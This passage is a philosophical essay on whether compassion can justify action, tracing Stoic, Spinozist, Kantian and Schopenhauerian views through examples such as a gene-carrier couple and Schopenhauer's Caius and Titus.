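# Whether compassion can justify action, and the place of emotion in moral reasoning

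## What compassion is, and what it would take for it to justify an action

Compassion is concern for someone because they suffer, together with a wish that the suffering end. People give it as their reason for actions as different as helping a stranger, stopping a medical treatment and deciding not to have a child. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far it can justify an action. Some put compassion at the centre of morality. Others think emotion comes over a person and may push her towards a good act or a bad one, so the feeling alone can't show that she acted well.

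Suppose a couple learn from a test that they both carry the same recessive gene for a painful illness. They are healthy themselves, because each has one working copy of the gene and one is enough. But each parent passes on one of their two copies at random, so any child they conceive has a 1 in 4 chance of receiving two faulty copies and having the illness. They have no way of having a child together without this risk. After some months they decide not to conceive, and when a friend asks why, they say they did it out of compassion.

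"Out of compassion" could mean several things in that answer. The couple may be saying that a feeling led them to act. They may be describing what they had in mind, which was the pain a child of theirs might go through. Or they may be defending the decision, and expect the friend to agree that it had some merit. People don't separate these meanings in ordinary talk, but they also say that they did things out of spite, and nobody takes that as a defence.

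### Compassion and its neighbours

In *Compassion*, the psychologists Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010) describe compassion as a feeling that comes from witnessing someone's suffering and leads to a wish to help. Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, analyses it as a belief that someone is badly off plus a desire to relieve this for the sufferer's own sake. Under this analysis, a landlord who mends the heating only to keep the rent coming in does not have compassion for his tenant, even though he wants her to be warm.

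The couple fit these definitions imperfectly, because they haven't witnessed any suffering. The psychologist Paul Gilbert's definition, which the study *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* adopts, is broader because it includes a commitment to preventing suffering as well as relieving it. Even so, the child they are concerned about doesn't exist, and never will if they keep to their decision.

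Empathy is feeling what another person feels, or what one thinks they feel. According to Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the empathiser must know that the feeling comes from the other person. Without that knowledge, the shared feeling is only emotional contagion, as when one crying baby sets off another.

Compassion can occur without empathy. Sverdlik's example is a relative whose Alzheimer's disease has left her demented but content. Her family feel compassion for her even though she has no distress for them to share. Sverdlik concludes that the proper occasion for compassion is misfortune, whether or not it hurts, but the narrower definition is enough for the couple because they are worried about pain. Empathy can also occur without compassion. If a dictator is distraught because her lackeys don't grovel enough, an aide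 might come to share her distress, but nobody will feel compassion for her, because nobody else regards the lack of grovelling as a misfortune. Unlike simple mirroring, compassion depends on the observer's own view of what is bad for a person.

Aristotle thought that people feel compassion only for troubles that could also happen to them. Sverdlik answers with a case from Thucydides, in which survivors of the plague at Athens knew they were now immune and felt all the more compassion for the sick. This matters for the couple because, as carriers, they will never have the illness themselves.

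Goetz and colleagues use "pity" for concern accompanied by the thought that the sufferer is one's inferior. A man who gives a beggar money while thinking him a lesser sort of person pities him. The same man may feel just as much concern at a friend's hospital bed without thinking of the friend as inferior. Sverdlik treats "pity" as just an older word for compassion that has picked up a condescending tone. Schopenhauer praised compassion and Nietzsche attacked it, and *Explorations into the nature and function of compassion* attributes part of their disagreement to Nietzsche's view that compassion is a form of pity.

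Personal distress is the anxiety that someone else's suffering causes in an observer, who then wants relief for herself. A train passenger who can't bear an injured man's groans might move to another carriage, which relieves her distress without helping him. If she had felt compassion, moving would not have relieved her. A bystander's action therefore often shows which feeling she had. The couple's decision doesn't, because not conceiving prevents both the child's pain and their having to watch it. They would make the same decision out of compassion or dread, and may not know themselves which it was.

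Some experimental evidence suggests a real difference between sharing someone's pain and caring about it. Singer describes a study in which people trained first in empathy and then in compassion, while a comparison group practised a memory technique. After the empathy training, participants felt worse when they watched emotional videos. After the compassion training, their positive feelings rose and their negative feelings returned to their starting level. Compassion training always came second, so the order may have affected the results. The results also rely on participants' ratings of their own moods.

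Writers use the terms for compassion and empathy inconsistently. Hume and Smith wrote "sympathy" for something close to what is now called empathy. The psychologist Daniel Batson uses "empathy" for tender, other-directed feelings, that is, compassion. The "empathic concern" in psychological questionnaires is also compassion, usually self-reported.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

A motivating reason is the consideration a person acted on. A justifying reason, which philosophers also call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, her motivating reason is also a justifying one. If she does it because her husband's low-sugar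 drinks company will profit, the good reason for the tax is still there, but she didn't act on it.

Othello kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she has been unfaithful. On the usage that most philosophers of action now follow, her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, because that is what he thinks about when he deliberates. Jealousy is the state he is in as he responds to it, though it is natural to call jealousy his reason. The fact that he believes her unfaithful explains the killing. Nothing justifies it, since she was faithful, and infidelity would not be a reason for murder anyway. The usage is partly a stipulation, and a minority still count mental states themselves among the reasons for which people act.

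The couple's answer to their friend now looks incomplete. Their motivating reason was that a child of theirs would have a 1 in 4 risk of a painful illness. Compassion was their response to that risk, and perhaps made it weigh as much with them as it did. But suppose the laboratory had swapped the samples and neither of them carries the gene. Their compassion might feel exactly the same. Their belief would still explain their decision, and the supposed risk would still have moved them, but there would be no actual risk to count in the decision's favour. Some philosophers would credit them with a "subjective" reason, because they acted sensibly on what they believed.

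A justifying reason may also be outweighed by a stronger one. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone at the table, that is a reason to keep quiet. So someone who says that compassion justifies the couple's decision could mean only that something counted in favour of it or, more strongly, that the couple were right all things considered. To defend the stronger claim, they would have to address the reasons against the decision, such as the three-in-four chance of a child without the illness.

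### What makes an emotion rational

People criticise one another's feelings as excessive, groundless or misplaced, and these criticisms differ in kind. An emotion is fitting when it suits its object. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of emotion theories, fear of a shark swimming beside you is fitting because the shark is dangerous. Fear of a convincing replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control is not fitting, even though it rests on good evidence. An emotion can also be useful without being fitting, as when a customer who has lost his receipt gets a refund by shouting at a clerk who has done nothing to deserve it.

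Compassion is open to the same criticisms. It is fitting towards serious suffering and misplaced towards the thwarted dictator. After the laboratory's mistake, the couple had good grounds for compassion even though there was no danger, as with the fear of the replica. Compassion can also be useful without being fitting. Another couple, who never wanted children, might talk themselves into feeling compassionate about it and find that their own parents stop complaining. That benefit is no evidence that a child of theirs would have suffered. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, discusses this confusion of usefulness with fittingness, which Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the conflation problem. Admiring a vain rich person may be useful, for example, but that doesn't make her admirable.

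Fittingness also differs from moral approval. Amusement can be a fitting response to a joke that is funny and sexist, even if it is wrong to laugh. Similarly, compassion might be a fitting response to a child's suffering without settling what anyone should do about it. Philosophers disagree about what fittingness is. Most think an emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly, while Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, ties fittingness to the particular person's cares and commitments, so two people could respond differently to the same object without either being mistaken.

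### Three questions in one

Asking whether compassion can justify an action raises three questions. Does compassion move us to act? Does it show us reasons that exist whether or not we feel it? Or does it create reasons that would not exist without it?

Compassion can move someone to act without justifying the action, as jealousy did when Othello killed Desdemona. It is harder to distinguish showing someone a reason from creating one. A railway timetable shows a traveller that she has reason to be at the station by six, whereas a promise to meet a friend there at six gives her a reason she didn't have before. If compassion works like the timetable, a couple who felt no compassion would have had just as much reason not to conceive, though they might have missed it. If it works like the promise, they would not have had that reason.

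Philosophers have defended both the view that compassion reveals reasons and the view that it creates them. Bagnoli, in the *Introduction* to a volume on morality and the emotions, describes a tradition that treats compassion as a way of perceiving the value of other people, which fits the first view. Theories that base reasons on desires tend towards the second. On a simple theory of this sort, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. A compassionate person's wish that someone's pain should end could give her a reason to act in the same way.

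Another possibility is that compassion plays no part in justifying the action. A single fact can be a reason for both an action and an emotion. A coming election, for example, may be a reason to register to vote and to be afraid. The risk of illness might likewise be a reason for the couple to feel compassion and, independently, a reason for them not to conceive.

### Rationalism and sentimentalism

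Answers to these questions usually belong to a larger view of morality. Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements rest on reason, and that people can know or follow them without relying on feeling. Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements, moral facts or moral knowledge depend on human feelings. Sentimentalists make four different claims of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) and Kauppinen both separate. Suppose the couple judge that it would be wrong for them to conceive.

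Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions are fundamentally what lead people to moral judgements, while their opponents say that reasoning or intellectual intuition does this. Judgement sentimentalists make a claim about what moral judgements consist in and what "wrong" means. They hold that to think an act wrong is, at least in part, to be in an emotional state such as disapproval, or else to have a belief about such states. Metaphysical sentimentalists make a claim about what would make such a judgement true. They think wrongness has to do with the feelings that an act causes or deserves, much as food is disgusting because of how people respond to it. Moral realists of the usual kind think an act can be wrong independently of anyone's responses, and error theorists think that nothing is wrong at all. Epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions of a suitable kind are a basic source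 of moral knowledge, where rationalists would again appeal to reasoning.

Some defenders of the metaphysical claim identify wrong acts with those that cause certain attitudes, and others with those that merit them. The difference matters whenever a crowd is furious with an innocent person, because the anger is real but unmerited. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, also describes a view on which feelings detect properties that exist independently of them, as the feeling of heat detects heat. Someone who holds this view is a sentimentalist of a sort, but still thinks that compassion reveals reasons without creating them.

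None of the four claims entails the others. Someone could believe that feelings produce nearly all moral judgements and also that those judgements are true or false whatever anyone feels. A rationalist can grant that compassion moves people to help, and even that it often alerts them to reasons they would have overlooked, so long as those reasons don't depend on compassion and a person without it could still find them. Sentimentalists needn't treat compassion as the most important moral feeling. Francis Hutcheson, writing in the 1720s, distinguished "exciting" reasons, which move people to act, from "justifying" ones, which he traced to a moral sense that approves or disapproves of motives. He thought this sense approves above all of a calm desire for the happiness of others, which he set apart from particular passions such as compassion.

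## Kant's case for duty without dependence on feeling

Immanuel Kant, the best-known moral rationalist, thought people have a duty to help others whether or not they feel anything for them. Some of his suspicion of compassion came from the Stoics, a school of philosophy that began in Athens around 300 BC.

### Stoic and Spinozist objections

The Stoics held that a good character is all anyone needs to live well. In their view, illness, poverty and bereavement can't ruin a good person's life, because they can't stop her from choosing well. In *Compassion: The Philosophical Debate*, Nussbaum (2001) finds three objections to compassion in this tradition.

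The most basic objection to compassion is that it rests on a false belief. Someone who feels compassion for a bankrupt merchant thinks that the merchant has lost something important. The Stoics disagreed, and Marcus Aurelius advised consoling such people as one would console a child who has lost a toy. If they were right, compassion would never be fitting. They also thought compassion was insulting. Slaves and free people have the same capacity for moral choice, and on the Stoic view, feeling sorry for a slave implies that bad luck has lowered his worth.

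The Stoics also complained that compassion is partial, since people feel it mostly for those they can see or easily imagine. This objection doesn't depend on the first, because someone who thinks hunger is terrible can still object that people feel for the beggar at their gate and forget the starving village over the hills.

The remaining objection connects compassion with anger. A man who thinks it terrible to lose one's home will feel compassion when a neighbour's house burns down, and he will want revenge if an enemy burns down his own. Seneca hoped that the emperor Nero would rule more gently if he cared less about wealth and insults. Seneca recommended mercy instead of compassion. A merciful judge shortens a sentence because he knows how hard it is to be good, and he needn't believe that the defendant's hardships were real misfortunes.

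Nussbaum, who defends compassion, thinks the first objection is too blunt. We can respect the way a widow bears her grief and still think she has lost something very important. If her husband's death were no real loss, there would be little fortitude to admire. The Stoics also had trouble keeping to their doctrine. Seneca told slave-owners not to beat or sexually abuse their slaves, though by his own theory such treatment does a slave no serious harm. Nussbaum concedes more to the charge of partiality, and would leave much of the work of helping people to institutions. But she doubts that anyone would come to care about strangers without first caring about particular people close to them. The Stoic argument shows that anger draws on the same attachments as compassion, but not whether compassionate people are more vengeful than others.

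Spinoza objects to pity in a short proof in his *Ethics* (1677). Pity is a kind of pain, so it is bad in itself. Its good effect is that it makes us try to free the sufferer from misery, but a person guided by reason would do that anyway, so for her pity is also useless. Spinoza adds that people who are easily moved often regret what they do, partly because they are fooled by false tears. He doesn't recommend indifference, though. His proof is about people guided by reason, and he calls someone inhuman if neither reason nor compassion moves him to help.

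The first step of the proof is strongest against compassion in the sense of shared pain. Singer's training study suggests that compassion in the sense of concern need not hurt. The second step assumes, as Kant must, that reason can move a person to help without the aid of feeling.

### The philanthropist

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks what gives an action moral worth, roughly the kind of goodness that earns the person acting moral esteem. An action can be right without having moral worth. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who wouldn't notice being cheated, because honest dealing is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, because duty isn't his reason for charging fairly.

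The shopkeeper's case is easy, since he is only looking after himself. Kant thinks it is much harder to judge people who do the right thing because they directly want to. He imagines a man who enjoys making other people happy and has no further motive of vanity or gain. Kant says this man's help conforms to duty, is amiable, and deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has "true moral worth". He compares it to the love of honour, which sometimes happens to serve the common good, as when a politician builds a hospital to get his name on it.

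Then a grief of his own leaves the man unable to feel anything about other people's troubles. He still has the means to help them, and he drags himself out of his numbness and does so purely because it is his duty. Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant then considers a man who never had much sympathy, who bears his own pain patiently and expects others to do the same. If this man helps people from duty, Kant thinks he shows a higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

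Kant's example of the grieving philanthropist need not mean that it is better to help people without feeling for them, though many readers have taken it that way. A little earlier, Kant says that obstacles make a good will shine more brightly by contrast, and the grief seems to serve this purpose. Nobody could tell whether duty alone would move the philanthropist to help until grief took away his sympathy.

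Kant first describes a man who enjoys spreading joy and enjoys it as his own achievement, which is not quite compassion. But Kant then says that grief has left the man unmoved by others' distress, so he evidently meant the argument to cover compassion as well.

Kant thinks moral requirements hold for every rational being, so duty cannot depend on feeling. If the duty to help came from sympathy, the cold man would not have it. Philosophers still dispute whether a person with no inclination to help has a reason to do so, with Thomas Nagel on Kant's side and Bernard Williams against. Kant also argues that nobody can feel something on command. When scripture tells people to love their enemies, he takes it to mean "practical" love, which consists in doing them good. He contrasts this with "pathological" love, which means love as a feeling and does not imply illness.

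### The argument from luck

Kant gives a third reason in the preface to the *Groundwork*. Unless people act for the sake of the moral law, he says, their conformity to it is "contingent and precarious", because other motives will produce right actions now and then and wrong ones more often. Barbara Herman illustrated the point in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). In her example, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and helps, and the load turns out to be stolen art.

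Suppose a woman sees a man struggling to carry a load out of a museum and helps him out of sympathy, not knowing that he is stealing it. Her sympathy responds to his struggle, but whether it is right to help also depends on other facts, such as who owns the load. She might feel exactly the same towards a museum porter, whom it would be right to help. Since the same feeling can lead to a right action and a wrong one, Kantians conclude that it can't be what makes the right one right.

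Kant explains the difference through the person's maxim, the rule on which she acts. She must be able to will that everyone act on it. A man who gets out of trouble by making a promise he doesn't intend to keep fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe promises and his own wouldn't help him. Kant thought a rule of never helping people in need fails as well. James (2024) notes in *Rousseau and Kant on the Moral Value of Compassion* that Kant's argument relies on the fact that human beings have needs and live together, and so depend on one another's help.

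Missing information does not fully explain what is wrong with Herman's helper. A conscientious person could also mistake the thief for a porter, but she would stop helping once she learned the truth. A helper moved only by sympathy would still have the same motive to help, since the thief would be just as tired.

The argument is weaker against the more modest claim that compassion responds to one reason among others. Herman's example is compatible with the thief's struggle being a reason to help him and the theft being a much better reason not to. For the couple who both carry the recessive gene, the argument shows that their compassion doesn't settle whether they were right not to conceive, but not that the suffering they feared counts for nothing.

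Kant also seems to exaggerate how unreliable compassion is. He offers no evidence that motives other than duty lead to wrong actions more often than right ones. Nussbaum points out that people usually feel compassion over the loss of things that are important, such as life, freedom, food and the people they love. She also says that compassion for Jewish victims sometimes broke through the rationalisations of Nazis. Those Nazis would have done better to trust their compassion than their idea of duty, so the sense of duty can mislead people too. A Kantian can fairly answer that their principles would have failed Kant's test, but someone who applies the test badly may be just as sure that she is doing her duty as someone who applies it well.

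Even if compassion were a reliable guide to right action, that would not mean it makes actions right, just as a smoke alarm that nearly always goes off when there is a fire does not cause the fire.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by adding conditions to the definition of compassion. In *Moral Interiority*, Piper defines it as understanding another's suffering, feeling for that person, and having a settled disposition to help in accordance with a moral principle. This sort of compassion is much less likely to lead anyone to help someone carry stolen paintings. But it is safer because of the principle, so a Kantian can accept the definition without conceding anything.

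### The duty to cultivate sympathy

Kant later treated feeling more favourably, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He distinguishes two ways of sharing other people's joys and sorrows. One is passive, and he compares it to catching warmth or a contagious disease from people nearby. The other is free and depends on the will, and only this second way is a duty.

In the standard English translation, the free kind of sympathy is a capacity and will to "share in others' feelings". Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, argues that the German verb is closer to "communicate". On her reading, the duty is to engage with people openly and in a way that takes account of feeling. An example would be going to the funeral of a friend's mother, whom one never met. An anonymous gift of money may fulfil the duty to help people in need, but it can't fulfil this one, because the recipient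 doesn't know who is sharing her trouble.

Writing after the *Groundwork*, Kant says that feeling compassion is not in itself a duty, but that people have an indirect duty to cultivate and use their natural compassionate feelings. They should therefore seek out the places where poor people are, and not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves pain. He adds that nature gave us this feeling to do what the thought of duty might not accomplish alone.

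Kant says little about how to cultivate a feeling, so Fahmy supplies an account. A person should expose herself to other people's joys and sorrows and work on whatever stops her responding to them, such as envy or resentment. She should also examine the feelings that result and resist those she can't endorse. For example, a juror may notice that a clever lawyer has made her feel sorry for a drunk driver. Fahmy thinks this practice can improve judgement as well as motivation. Someone who wouldn't mind hearing that her cooking was bad might see a friend wince at the same remark and be more careful next time.

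Nussbaum objects that Kant treats compassion as an unthinking impulse, so for him it can only work like a bell, signalling that someone is suffering but not what is wrong or why it matters. She imagines a Kantian who visits the poor and sees only their human dignity, which is already complete and which no gift could increase. But Kant thinks people have a duty to promote one another's happiness, so he must believe that poverty and illness are serious misfortunes. In Nussbaum's view, someone who believes this and also respects the sufferer will have compassion. Her criticism does real damage to Kant's theory of emotion but less to his theory of duty, because a Kantian could agree that compassion contains true judgements about what people need and still say that the duty to help doesn't come from it.

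James finds a further role for compassion in Kant. In a work on anthropology, Kant says that nature gave people compassion as a "temporary surrogate of reason", to guide them until their reason is strong enough. Compassion could hardly do that if its agreement with morality were "purely accidental", as Kant says elsewhere. James explains how it might work using *Emile*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's book about the education of an imaginary boy. Before the boy learns pity, he loves his sister as he loves his watch, and other people matter to him only if they are useful or pleasant. When he begins to notice that they suffer, he wonders why. He knows from his own experience that suffering comes from wanting something and not getting it, so he comes to see that other people have their own aims that matter to them.

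For Kant, a thing with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value, whereas a person has dignity, and nobody may treat her merely as a means. James argues that compassion prepares people to recognise this difference before they can give reasons for it. He thinks adults still need compassion because they are always liable to slip back into treating others as useful objects. If he is right, Schopenhauer was wrong to say that Kant denied compassion any moral value. A rationalist can accept James's account, because it holds that compassion helps people see a dignity that others have whether or not anyone feels compassion for them.

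The account is partly James's own construction, since Kant doesn't spell out this role. It also has to fit with a passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant says that compassion burdens right-thinking people when it comes before any thought of duty, and makes them wish to be free of it. James replies that Kant has in mind an ideal of moral purity that human beings may never reach. A harder problem is that people feel compassion for beings that, in Kant's view, lack dignity. Rousseau's boy is also distressed by the convulsions of a dying animal, and Kant didn't think that animals have dignity. Compassion may be good at alerting people to suffering, but it may be at best an approximate guide to what Kant thought gives people their special status.

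### The visitor in the hospital

In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker asks you to imagine that you are in hospital, bored and restless as you recover from a long illness, when a visitor arrives. You tell him how kind he is to have come across town, and he says he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it literally. He didn't come because he likes you or wanted to cheer you up. Most people would find the visit disappointing, and Stocker thinks something is wrong with a moral theory that recommends such a motive.

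Kantians have replied that this visitor misunderstands his duty. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that Kant's duties of love are mainly duties to have certain ends, and only secondarily duties to do particular things. A person who has made her friend's happiness one of her ends goes to the hospital to cheer him up, not to complete a list of required visits. If Fahmy is right about sympathetic participation, a visitor who sits by the bed and takes no interest in how the patient feels has not fulfilled his whole duty.

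Piper goes further in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, and argues that without moral concepts, people couldn't recognise the situations in which compassion is appropriate. A visitor who thinks of the patient as a friend who deserves help is already using such concepts, and they are part of what moves her to feel for him. This may be true of many adults, but it is doubtful as a claim about compassion in general, since Rousseau's "natural pity" leads people to help before they reflect. It also doesn't quite answer Stocker's complaint, because the patient doesn't object to a visitor having moral concepts, so long as she came to see him.

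A better reply is that duty can stay in the background. A woman may visit a sick friend because she misses him, but she wouldn't go if it meant leaving her small children alone in the house. Her sense of duty limits what she does out of affection, and she needn't think about it during the visit. This answers the charge that Kantians must be cold. But if affection brought her, Kant's verdict on the cheerful philanthropist seems to apply to her too, and her visit deserves praise and encouragement but lacks moral worth. A Kantian can accept this by saying that moral worth is only one of the good things an action can have, and that her friend was hoping for company rather than judging her character. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that kindness is itself a moral quality.

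Kant's view looks better when an illness is long. Suppose a woman visits her sick brother every Sunday for two years. On some Sundays she is too tired to feel anything for him, but she goes anyway because she thinks she ought to. Her brother would probably rather she came than waited for the feeling to return, and he might admire her more if he knew. He would be hurt only if he learned that she had felt nothing for him on any of her visits.

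## Schopenhauer's case that compassion is the only moral motive

Kant held that helping someone out of sympathy alone has no moral worth. Half a century later, Arthur Schopenhauer argued that an action has moral worth only if it comes from compassion. He wrote *The Basis of Morality* (1840, English translation 1903) for a competition in which the Danish Royal Society of Sciences asked where the foundation of morality lies. It was the only entry but did not win. The judges said that he hadn't proved his case and had been rude about eminent philosophers.

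### The critique of Kant

Schopenhauer thought that telling people they ought to do something makes sense only if a reward or punishment backs it up. The Ten Commandments meet this condition because God enforces them. Kant kept the language of command but wanted moral requirements to hold without enforcement, which Schopenhauer considered a contradiction. He also accused Kant of later reintroducing reward through the doctrine that virtue and happiness finally come together in a "highest good". In Schopenhauer's view, anyone who obeys a command for the sake of a reward is acting only out of self-interest.

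An "ought" doesn't always depend on a threat of punishment. Someone who knows that the shops shut at six and that it is now seven ought to conclude that the shops are shut, even though nobody will punish her if she doesn't. Kant thought that moral requirements also bind people through reason. Schopenhauer's remarks about the Ten Commandments may explain where the language of duty came from, but they don't show that Kant was wrong.

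Schopenhauer's objection about motivation is better. Kant tests a rule by whether everyone could act on it, and Schopenhauer asks why a selfish man would ever think of applying that test. The man would already have to want some limit on his selfishness, so something else must have moved him first. Schopenhauer thinks an abstract principle is about as much use against strong passions as a syringe against a large fire. He suspects that Kant's cold philanthropist, who helps people without caring about them, acts only out of fear.

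Schopenhauer also separates acting well from acting rationally. Great crimes often need careful reasoning, and a swindler may weigh every risk correctly for years. A man who gives away money he will need more urgently himself tomorrow is noble but unreasonable. A Kantian would reply that the swindler reasons well only about how to get what he wants. Still, the distinction explains why Schopenhauer doesn't offer compassion as a rational ground for helping anyone. He says compassion rests on no arguments and needs none.

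### The proof by elimination

Schopenhauer starts from actions that people already credit with moral worth and asks what could have motivated them. In one example, a fugitive secretly leaves a treasure with a poor man, who keeps it safe and gives it back. Schopenhauer admits that nobody can observe a motive, so such cases won't convince a determined cynic. But he thinks few people seriously doubt that such cases happen. Cartwright notes that Schopenhauer rejected the theory that all human actions aim at the actor's own well-being.

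Schopenhauer then argues by elimination. Every action needs a motive, and a motive can move someone only through weal or woe, meaning whatever suits a being's will or goes against it. So every action ultimately aims at the weal or woe of either the person acting or someone else. If it aims at her own, it is egoistic and has no moral worth. An action with moral worth must therefore aim at another person's weal or woe, and this must move her as directly as her own usually does. Schopenhauer thinks this is possible only if she identifies with the other person to some extent, so that she feels his woe and wants it to end. People do this every day, and he calls it compassion.

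Schopenhauer defines egoism very broadly. It includes helping people in order to get into heaven, win their respect, support a custom that may benefit you one day, or live up to a high opinion of yourself. He even counts working on your own moral perfection as egoistic.

Schopenhauer holds that three incentives lie behind everything people do. Egoism is the desire for one's own weal, malice is the desire for other people's woe, and compassion is the desire for other people's weal. A man who pays for his neighbour's operation may hope for a favour in return, want to shame another neighbour who refused to pay, or just want his neighbour's pain to stop. His generosity has moral worth only in the last case. A complete list would also include the desire for one's own woe, but adding it wouldn't undermine the proof, because Schopenhauer thinks moral worth depends only on how people treat others.

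A Kantian will say that Schopenhauer's list of motives leaves out respect for duty. Suppose a man promised his dying aunt that he would scatter her ashes on a certain hill. Nobody else knows about the promise, and it is raining. He may go simply because he promised. Schopenhauer treats it as an axiom that only weal and woe can move anyone, so he has to say that the man wants to spare himself some guilt, or that the dead woman's weal somehow moves him. Kant would reject the axiom.

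The proof also has a gap at the end. It shows at most that an action with moral worth must aim at another person's good for that person's sake. Schopenhauer calls this motive *Mitleid*, literally "suffering with". He thinks that a compassionate person feels the sufferer's pain but never forgets whose pain it is, so his word covers empathy as well as compassion. But Hutcheson's calm desire for the happiness of others, which needn't involve any shared pain, would meet the proof's requirement just as well.

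Schopenhauer adds that only suffering moves us directly. He thinks pleasure is just the end of some pain or want, so a happy person doesn't move us unless we have some other tie to him. Marshall, in *Schopenhauer's Titus Argument*, considers a friend with a pleasant life who wants help preparing for an interview for an even better job. Helping her seems to have some moral value, but she isn't suffering. Marshall replies on Schopenhauer's behalf that Schopenhauer counts any frustrated desire as suffering. This saves the theory, but few people would say they felt compassion for a contented friend who wanted a better job.

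### Justice, kindness and the need for principles

According to Schopenhauer, moral philosophers all accept the rule that you should harm no one and help everyone as far as you can, and disagree only about its basis. He derives both halves of the rule from compassion. In its lower degree, compassion stops people from hurting others, which is the virtue of justice. In its higher degree, it moves them to help others, which he calls loving-kindness. For example, someone who finds a purse may decide not to keep it when he pictures the owner's distress. Schopenhauer points out that notices about lost money often mention that the loser is poor. If the finder also gave the owner some of his own money, that would be loving-kindness.

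Schopenhauer even proposes a measure of injustice:

injustice ∝ harm to the other person ÷ gain to oneself

Schopenhauer measures injustice by dividing the harm to the victim by the wrongdoer's gain. A starving man who steals a loaf commits only a small injustice, because he does the baker little harm and may save his own life. A rich landowner who tricks a poor man out of his last penny commits a large one, because he does great harm for almost no gain. To measure justice, Schopenhauer inverts the fraction, so a penniless labourer who returns a rich man's purse of gold acts very justly. But the formula also makes a theft less unjust the more the thief gains from the same amount of harm. That seems right for the starving man, but not for a burglar who sells what he stole for a high price.

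Animals can suffer, so compassion extends to them, and Schopenhauer counts this as evidence for his theory. He tells of a hunter in Africa who shot an elephant, found her calf beside the body the next morning, and felt as if he had committed a murder. Schopenhauer still thinks eating meat is acceptable, because he believes that more intelligent creatures feel more pain and that people in cold countries would suffer more without meat than animals do from a quick death.

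Justice is harder to derive from compassion when a wrong has no obvious victim. Schopenhauer admits that nobody can feel compassion for a state treasury. He explains that people still disapprove of cheating it because doing so breaks a general rule of respecting everyone's rights, on which honest conduct depends.

Schopenhauer also needs such rules because compassion comes and goes, and would often come too late if people waited for it. A good person therefore learns from the harm that unjust acts cause, adopts the rule of harming no one, and keeps to it even when she feels no compassion. Schopenhauer compares principles to a reservoir that stores water from a spring that doesn't always flow. If someone is about to break the rule, thinking of the victim's distress can renew the rule's force.

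Schopenhauer says this about justice, but it also applies to the woman who visits her sick brother on Sundays when she is too tired to feel anything. Her earlier compassion still affects what she does, because she made a rule of it. This brings Schopenhauer closer to Kant than he would have liked. On those Sundays she may think only that she ought to go, as Kant's cold man does. Schopenhauer would find moral worth in her visit but not in the cold man's, because her rule began with compassion. Yet she may not remember how the rule began, and its origin may not affect how she treats her brother.

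### Caius and Titus

Schopenhauer tests his conclusion on two imaginary young men, Caius and Titus. Each loves a woman who prefers someone else and decides to murder his rival, certain that nobody will ever suspect him. Both men give up the plan while preparing to carry it out.

Schopenhauer lets the reader choose Caius's reason for sparing his rival, so long as it isn't compassion. Caius may say that he feared God's judgment, that his maxim could not be a law for all rational beings, or, following Adam Smith, that spectators would not have sympathised with him. Titus says that preparing for the murder made him think about his rival instead of his own passion. He saw clearly for the first time what was going to happen to the man, pitied him, and couldn't kill him. Schopenhauer asks the reader which man is better, which had the purer motive, and which they would rather trust with their own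 fate.

Most readers probably prefer Titus, but this is partly because Schopenhauer has Caius explain himself so badly. A theory of what makes murder wrong needn't describe what a good man thinks when he decides not to kill. Marshall imagines a Titus who cites Schopenhauer's own deeper theory and says he stopped because he saw that the distinction between individuals was an illusion. This Titus sounds no better than Caius. A more sensible Kantian Caius could say that his rival is a person like himself and deserves respect.

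Marshall still thinks the story makes a fair point. On his reading, a moral motive should come directly from grasping what will happen to the person affected, without a further principle or emotion. Stocker's example of the hospital patient probably supports the same view. The Kantian Caius becomes more likeable when he talks about his rival instead of his maxim. But he is talking about respect, so the story doesn't show that compassion is the only good motive.

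Schopenhauer calls the test a decisive experiment. Marshall compares it to Newton's experiment with a prism in a dark room. The certainty that nobody will find out rules out fear of the police, just as the darkness kept out other light. However, when a judge has to sentence a man for a horrible crime, an impartial sense of justice may seem a better motive than compassion for him. Schopenhauer thought that the desire to see criminals suffer in return came from a failure to see that criminals and their victims are ultimately one. A reader who doesn't believe this has less reason to dismiss the example of the judge.

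The question about trust is the least convincing. Titus planned a murder and stopped only because he happened to picture his victim in time. A Caius who really believes in hell might be a safer rival. Marshall takes Schopenhauer to mean that compassion makes a person more reliable, other things being equal, which is easier to accept.

The story doesn't explain what is wrong with the murder either. The murder would have been equally wrong for both men, and both had the same reason to spare their rivals. Titus's compassion also differs from Schopenhauer's usual description, because the rival isn't suffering and, now that Titus has changed his mind, won't be. The same is true of the couple who decide not to conceive.

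### What the metaphysics adds

Schopenhauer found compassion mysterious. People don't share a nervous system, so it is hard to see how one person's pain could directly move another. In the last part of the essay, which he calls an optional appendix, he answers that people are not ultimately separate.

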